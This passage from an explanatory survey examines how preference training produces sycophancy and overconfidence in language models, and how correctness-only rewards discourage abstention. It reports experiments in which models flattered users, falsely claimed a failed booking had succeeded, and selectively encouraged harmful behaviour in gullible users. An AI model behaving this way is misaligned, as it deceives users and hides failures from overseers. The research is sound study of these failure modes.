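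Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave early evidence for this explanation. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even when a user only tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

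"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human judgements could be responsible for models' tendency to agree with users. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

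The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and scored possible replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Replies that agreed with the user scored higher than bare corrections 95% of the time, but the agreeing replies were elaborate, each selected from 4,096 attempts using a reward model, while the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, though on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access showed a similar pattern, choosing the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

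Some kinds of sycophancy increased as reinforcement learning trained Claude 2 against this reward model. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, two kinds decreased. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

### From biased choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation of why the effect can go either way. By their covariance identity, a behaviour becomes more common if it tends to accompany high rewards among the base model's responses. They apply this to prompts in which the user says something false. Let $y_1$ be a response from the base model that agrees with the user and $y_0$ one that corrects the user. The *mean reward gap* is

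$$\Delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1}\big[r(x,y_1)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[r(x,y_0)\big]$$

When training is gentle, sycophancy on that prompt rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

The gap comes from *mixed pairs*, in which one response agrees and the other corrects. A comparison between two agreeing responses may show which is better written, but it carries no information about whether raters like agreement. If $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ is the chance that a rater picks the agreeing response, the bias in the data is the average log-odds over mixed pairs:

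$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1}\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference between their scores. So if the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, $B$ equals $\Delta$, and the gap is already in the data before anyone trains a policy.

$B$ can be negative even when raters usually choose agreement. Suppose that in nine mixed pairs out of ten, raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, and in the tenth they choose it only 1% of the time because it contains something outrageous. Raters therefore choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09. Gentle training on these choices would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

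Raters' choices may not fit any set of scores, for example if they prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Shapira and colleagues show that $B$ and the gap can then have opposite signs. They prove that the gap is still positive when $B$ exceeds a margin that depends on how far the reward model's predictions are from the raters' choices.

Optimisation then enlarges the bias. Suppose a base model agrees with a false claim half the time, raters choose agreement over correction in 60% of comparisons between the two, and every agreeing response scores exactly 0.41 higher than every correction. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model agrees 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With $\beta$ at 5, it agrees 88% of the time.

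### Testing the prediction

To find out how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests and generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's position in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. Agreement received a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one.

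They then used *best-of-N* selection, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on prompts with a positive gap and decreased on prompts with a negative gap, as predicted. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

The best-of-N result is less impressive than it sounds because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. This didn't guarantee the outcome, though, because the gap was an average over responses from a different model, while best-of-N depends on the few highest-scoring responses.

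The 30–40% figure is also uncertain. The two sets of instructions probably produced different styles as well as different opinions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured the more encouraging style. Agreement also isn't always an error, since one template has the user suggest the correct answer and one question asks for the model's favourite colour. Even if the figure is accurate, correction received higher reward on most prompts, so optimisation should usually reduce sycophancy on those.

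### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. The penalty that just prevents an increase in sycophancy is

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing and correcting responses. In the example above, $\lambda$ comes to 0.41, which cancels the gap exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the base model, this penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Since calculating a penalty for each prompt would be expensive, they also describe a version with a single penalty for all prompts.

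They didn't train a model with the minimal penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, so the general approach can work. Nobody has shown that this penalty preserves more of the other benefits of preference training than a cruder one would.

A penalty for agreeing with false claims would also be difficult to use. Developers would need to know which prompts contain a false claim and have software that reliably detects agreement. Agreement can be implicit, as when a response accepts the premise of a question, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The penalty also only holds sycophancy at the base model's level, which may already be too high.

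### When voters judge answers to their own questions

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the prompt writer's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when prompt writers judge the responses themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such judgements produces more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' judgements, but they haven't tested this.

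In Arena and HUMAINE, people judge responses to their own prompts, and sycophantic responses had a small advantage in HUMAINE. Neither shows whether authorship is the cause, because neither had strangers judge the same pairs for comparison. The crowdworkers in the study by Sharma and colleagues were strangers to the user, and they still sometimes preferred responses that agreed with the user. Authorship could also matter only when a prompt reveals an opinion, which a simple question about the capital of Mongolia does not.

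### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the following dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
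| 27 April | It concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives |
| 28 April | It begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | It publishes its detailed explanation |

OpenAI's first explanation for the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, more specific explanation was that the update combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

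OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiments that removed one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the ratings. But the account fits the theory well, because adding a reward with a positive gap to one with a negative gap can make the total gap positive, even if most of the reward still comes from the original source.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it was unlikely to catch a fault that users enjoy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

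### Users and hired annotators

Human feedback can come from a product's users or from paid annotators, and the two sources have different weaknesses. Annotators usually have no personal stake in the answer, but users may be rating advice about their own plans or criticism of their own writing. Users also usually rate one response without seeing an alternative. However, their feedback is free, and a popular product receives it constantly. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert says developers could also learn from users' behavior, such as regenerating a response or closing the tab, but warns that reinforcement learning would probably exploit such a reward. Arena's votes share features of both sources because they come from users who compare two responses.

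In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models, to test how badly such training could go wrong. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

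In the most troubling result, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else normal advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little or no change. These users were easy to spot because the researchers had put hints in their background descriptions that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users give fewer clues, and the simulated ratings may not resemble real ones. Still, the experiment shows a small minority of users can teach a model bad behaviour that would not show up in average ratings.

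### Sycophancy without sycophantic data

Raters' preference for agreement is one possible cause, but there may be others. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data, dropped a correct answer after a user challenged it. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO and stayed there through later training on verifiable rewards.

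Most of this effect came from DPO pairs that involved no human preferences. For those pairs, the developers had treated every response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the winner and every response from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, as the loser. Across the whole dataset, winners agreed with the user slightly less often than losers (5.9% versus 6.4%), and when only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it won just 10.6% of the time. But Qwen3-32B gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model seems to have picked up this difference from unrelated text. When the winners and losers were swapped, the rate at which the trained model gave in fell to 0.6%.

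Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models. The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair predicted the result well, with an $R^2$ of 0.76. But larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so the pairs that differed most in sycophancy probably also differed most in ability, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the two. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious training pairs made little difference.

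Other training stages matter as well. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. They found two behaviours with different origins:

- **Deferring to a claim in the prompt.** Every base model did this, and a professor's opinion moved it more than that of an unreliable stranger. Much of the effect was simple priming. Merely mentioning an option, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.
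- **Giving in after a challenge.** Base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every fine-tuned model gave in more often than its base model, and this began with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

DPO made the second behaviour worse in OLMo-2 but reduced it in Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues also measured a slight fall in Tülu 3. Preference training therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

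### Have newer models improved?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant progress in reducing sycophancy. According to OpenAI figures quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

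After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to test for sycophancy before each release. The improvement followed these promises, but the published figures don't show which change produced it. Research on open models suggests other methods. Blank and colleagues recommend drawing the preferred and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select them from a large and varied pool. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic responses just by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation that the reward model scored.

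*GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that training against obvious sycophancy may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice. Williams and colleagues saw something like this when they used a language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The filtering helped somewhat, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead. Sycophancy is also hard to measure. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure it, and find that researchers don't check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. A low score on one test may not carry over to another.

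### Confident models that still give in

Yao and colleagues found that fine-tuning made models both more confident in their answers and quicker to give in to a user's suggestion. They measured a model's *lead*, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. A suggestion changes the answer only if it reduces the lead to zero or below. For example, a suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 can change the answer if the lead was 1.5, but not if it was 3.

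Fine-tuning increased the chosen answer's typical lead over the second choice by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy on most tests changed by only a few points. The fine-tuned models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy. The larger lead made them look less sycophantic when the user's suggestion came with the question, because the suggestion rarely overcame it, but it also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

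Strongly favoring the right answer protected the models much less in conversation. When the user suggested a wrong answer after the model had given the right one, the finished models switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the suggestion came with the question. OLMo-2 switched even on all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5 was an exception, switching on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

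*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the usual reference for the loss of calibration, and notes that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO, which suggests that the loss comes from the preference stage.

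The training objectives help explain the overconfidence. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model gets the lowest loss by matching the true frequencies in its data, so overconfidence raises its loss. Preference training doesn't penalise overconfidence in this way. Suppose a base model gives one answer a 70% probability and another 30%, and in such cases the first is right 70% of the time. If the first answer earns 1 point more and $\beta$ is 2, training raises its probability to about 95%, though it is still right only 70% of the time. This can happen even if the raters make no mistakes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a similar explanation, *preference collapse*, in which optimising for preferences makes a model neglect alternative answers that may be correct.

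### Rewards for sounding sure

Preference training also leads models to overstate their confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a range of ratings, while versions trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

To look for the cause of overconfidence, researchers added a random confidence rating to each response from a standard test for reward models. When two copies of the same response differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the response was bad. Preference data seldom contains numerical confidence ratings, so the reward models had probably generalised from a preference for assertive wording. That would fit the HUMAINE result that well-judged hedging slightly lowers a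 response's chance of winning.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives the reward model extra training in which high confidence wins on responses that people preferred and low confidence wins on responses that they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the response without its confidence rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is a constant the researchers set to 2. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward for a response that scores 1 point above average and subtracts 0.8 from the reward for one that scores 1 point below.

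Both methods improved calibration without a general loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the first method reduced Llama3-8B's expected calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Neither method uses gold answers, which makes them easy to apply but also limits them. They train a model to be confident when the reward model scores its answer highly, so a persuasive wrong answer still earns a bonus for confidence.

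More recent work suggests that further training can restore calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Replacing human preferences with a reward for correct answers doesn't prevent overconfidence by itself. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics problems with only this reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and it became more overconfident.

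## What happens when only correct answers are rewarded?

When developers reward only correct answers, raters' preferences no longer affect training, and the model usually gets more questions right on the task it is trained on. It also tends to stop saying that it doesn't know an answer. Both effects come from how the reward scores each question.

### One training step

Suppose a passage gives the areas of several African lakes, and the question is which one is the largest. The gold answer is "Lake Victoria". A training step with GRPO goes like this:

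1. The model writes several responses, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer between two markers.
2. A program extracts the final answer and sets the reasoning aside.
3. It compares the final answer with the gold answer by exact match or token F1. The result is the reward.
4. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, and the update reinforces the better responses, reasoning included.

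The table shows five invented responses.

| Response | Exact match | Advantage | F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lake Victoria", after comparing the areas | 1 | 1.22 | 1 | 0.99 |
| "Lake Victoria", after misreading the passage | 1 | 1.22 | 1 | 0.99 |
| "Victoria" | 0 | −0.82 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| "Lake Tanganyika" | 0 | −0.82 | 0.5 | −0.36 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.71 |

Under exact match, the model has to learn the dataset's phrasing as well as its facts. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so the wrong answer "Lake Tanganyika" gets half marks for the word "lake", while "I don't know" gets 0. If the group had contained only these two answers, the model would have learned nothing under exact match, because both would have scored 0, but F1 would have reinforced the wrong answer. A reward based on F1 can therefore encourage guessing even on questions that the model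 never gets right.

The first two responses get the same reward, although only one used the passage properly. The reward doesn't depend on the explanation, evidence or tone, so a blunt answer is rewarded the same as a carefully hedged one. The reasoning may still improve, because good reasoning tends to accompany right answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 92% when the answer was right and 12% when it was wrong. Training on outcomes alone raised the model's overall reasoning score from 50% to 57%.

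### Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reward to teach models to look things up. At any point in its reasoning, the model can write a search query between two markers. Software then runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages, after which the model continues reasoning and can search again or give its final answer. The reward depends only on whether that answer exactly matches the correct one, with nothing extra for searching, good queries or correct formatting.

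The update skips the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them. Including their tokens lowered average accuracy from 43.1% to 34.3%.

They trained on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one article. They then tested on those two datasets and five others: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The table shows the averages for Qwen2.5-7B.

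| Method | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| Retrieving passages once before answering, no training | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

The 41% gain over single retrieval that the paper reports is relative, and the absolute gain is 12.7 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 27.0% to 32.5%. Both results use whichever starting point did better, the base model or its instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model reached only 38.5%.

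Some of the gain may have come from learning how to phrase answers, since the single-retrieval model had no training on the short gold answers. But the model's behaviour also changed. Over the first 100 steps its responses got shorter as it dropped filler, and then they grew again as it searched more often. Searching became more common because it led to right answers, although it earned no reward itself. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar system, trained with GRPO and without demonstrations of reasoning.

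Newer agents score higher than Search-R1, which answers 33.7% of questions correctly on average across HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that averaged 55.2% on the same three datasets. The gap overstates the progress, because a language model judged the newer agent's answers and would accept wordings that exact match rejects. The newer agent also began by imitating 5,000 search sessions from a much larger model, and it scored 49.3% without that stage.

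Small models can also do well on reading tasks. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used TimeQA, which asks what was true at a particular time according to a passage. After imitation and reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on exact match by 3.5 points on the easy questions and 5.8 on the hard ones. However, GPT-4o is an old model and hadn't been trained on the expected answer format.

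### Why guessing pays

The break-even rule for the Omniscience Index also applies to rewards. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right, $q$, is above $c/(1+c)$. That threshold is 0.5 when $c$ is 1 and 0.75 when $c$ is 3. Under a 0/1 reward, $c$ and the threshold are both 0, so even a guess with one chance in a thousand of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". This incentive matters more in training than in a benchmark that only ranks finished models, because the reward changes the model.

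If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all other responses earn 0, an abstention can never get a positive advantage in GRPO, because no response scores lower. Wrong answers can't either, so in theory both become less likely by the same proportion. But a real model uses the same weights for every question. Training favours answering over abstaining on questions where the model's guesses are sometimes right, and this tendency probably carries over to questions where its guesses are almost never right.

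Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the whole field encourages bluffing in this way. The first part of their argument explains why pretrained models make false statements at all. They prove that a model produces errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

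The second part explains why later training doesn't fix this. Developers could teach a model to admit ignorance, but they also want it to score well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. If two models know the same things but only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses ranks higher. Adding a few tests for hallucination won't change this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

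"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to benchmarks to answer only if more than $t$ confident, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. This penalty comes from solving the threshold formula for $c$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75% confidence, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the penalty matters because a good model can then adjust to it and score highest at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, which model scores highest depends on the penalty the graders chose.

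The proof that abstaining is never optimal under 0/1 grading assumes that some answer would earn the point. On a question with no correct answer, guessing and abstaining both earn 0, so the model's choice depends on what it learned from other questions.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a reply to Kalai and colleagues, points out that they name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. It presents its own experiments as a complement to their theory. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets the theory beside two other explanations. One is that human raters reward agreement. The other is a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, so developers could manage hallucination but never eliminate it. However, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always says "I don't know"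 makes no false statements, so limits on knowledge don't force a model to bluff. The experiments below help isolate the effect of incentives by starting from the same model and varying the reward.

### Accuracy rises and abstention disappears

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The models had no search tool, and a larger language model judged the answers.

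| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |

After training, both models got many more questions right and never abstained. Llama had seldom abstained before, so its wrong answers fell. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions, and it now gave 14 more right answers per hundred questions and 18.5 more wrong ones. That is an improvement only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about three-quarters of the benefit from a right one.

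Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them problems with no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one test before training and only 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training.

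Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 81% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 1%. Its average accuracy on five tests of ordinary mathematics fell from 53% to 50%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing from the same mixture and began to abstain only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

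The Qwen2.5-7B base model also learned to decline 94% of unanswerable factual questions, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. This evidence is less convincing because they didn't test the model on factual questions that do have answers. A model that declined nearly all factual questions would have scored just as well.

Zhang and colleagues tried the same remedy on search agents, with inconsistent results. When they trained an agent from scratch on a mixture containing 30% unanswerable questions, it declined 52% of the test questions and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. An agent that had first imitated a stronger model declined only 2% after training on the same mixture.

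### Paying for "I don't know"

Another option is to reward abstention directly. If abstaining earns $a$, answering has the higher expected reward when $q>(a+c)/(1+c)$. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) set $c$ to 1 and varied $a$ on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with GRPO. The results columns show percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

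| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite (right / wrong / abstained) | Qwen (right / wrong / abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The thresholds explain much of this. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining had no benefit at a reward of −0.5, and neither model abstained. Granite answers only about half the questions correctly, so once the threshold reached 50%, it abstained on most of them. At 65%, it abstained on every question, though it should still have answered those it was very likely to get right.

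Qwen's result at 0.3 looks better. Its wrong answers fell to 10.3% of the questions, from 32.5% before training, when it had no option to abstain. A fairer baseline is the untrained model with the option to choose "I don't know", which was wrong on 27.3% and right on 65.4%. Compared with that, training reduced both wrong and right answers by 17 percentage points. The remaining answers were more reliable (82% correct, up from 71%), but someone who minds a wrong answer exactly as much as they value a right one would gain nothing from the training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

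On open-ended mathematics problems, rewarding abstention did not by itself teach Granite to abstain. The untrained model said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time, so training could almost never reinforce an abstention. Accuracy still rose from 46% to 66%. To get abstentions, Jha and colleagues first trained the model to imitate a set of answers after replacing a random 30% of them with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems and answered 26% incorrectly, about half as many as the untrained model, but its accuracy was only 35%.

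Wei and colleagues had more success with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied documents that might help. The two-level version of the reward penalized an abstention as much as a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
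|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-level reward lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with the two-level reward, but halved the number of wrong answers. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-level reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the two-level reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

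The same rewards worked much less well in Gao and colleagues' experiments. On Natural Questions without search, Llama's accuracy fell from 38.7% to 34.9%, and Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions. Both models started well below the 50% threshold there, whereas Llama started close to it on CRAG. Results also depend on the checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, the model gave almost no correct answers and abstained on about 96% of the questions. A strict check probably marks many right answers wrong because of their wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

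### Avoiding the collapse

In the most extreme case, Zhang and colleagues gave search agents a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for an abstention, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was above 5%. An agent trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of the questions. With no reward for abstaining, the same agent had reached 49% accuracy.

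GRPO's formula helps explain why a model can end up always abstaining. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and the abstentions always have the higher reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the size of the difference, so an abstention worth 0.05 gets the same advantage as one worth 1. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Once every response in every group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model can't learn to stop abstaining.

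One remedy, KARL, rewards an abstention only when none of the responses in the group is correct. If at least one is correct, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. Training has two stages, and in the first, half the questions use the plain 0/1 reward so that the model learns to answer what it can. Llama ended with 42.7% right, 16.7% wrong and 40.6% abstentions. This is better than the untrained model, but it still answered far fewer questions correctly than with the 0/1 reward alone, which reached 56.3%. When the first stage used only the 0/1 reward, abstentions disappeared and the second stage couldn't bring them back, because the model no longer produced any to reinforce.

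Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. They use an earlier version of the model that never abstains to estimate its chance $p$ of answering correctly, and start from a reward of $1-p^{\gamma}$. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the model more willing to answer. At $\gamma=0.2$, their best setting, answering has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above about 25%. The reward for abstaining also falls if the model abstains more often than expected and rises if it abstains less. For the agent that had imitated a stronger model, training with this reward raised abstentions from 1% to 19% and accuracy on attempted questions from 56% to 66%, while overall accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 produced similar reliability but lowered overall accuracy to 48.8%.

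A reward for abstaining can also be too small to have much effect. On TimeQA, Zhou and colleagues gave 1 point for correctly saying that a question had no answer. A correct answer to an answerable question earned 2 points, 1 for exact match and 1 for its ROUGE score. If a model's answer is certain to be right whenever the question has one, abstaining earns more on average only when the chance that the question has no answer is above two-thirds. Partial credit from ROUGE adds to the incentive to answer. Reinforcement learning improved detection of unanswerable questions by 20% over imitation alone, but the researchers still found signs of overconfidence.

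### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method they call RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$r=o-(s-o)^2$$

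where $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81.

If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $s$ equals $q$, and it is then $q^2$. This grows with $q$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly. It gains nothing by choosing an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, even though that confidence would be perfectly accurate. Not every calibration score has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

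Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA in which two-thirds of the examples lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. In the last four columns, "other tests" refers to averages over six other datasets, and the remaining results are for HotpotQA itself.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
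|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

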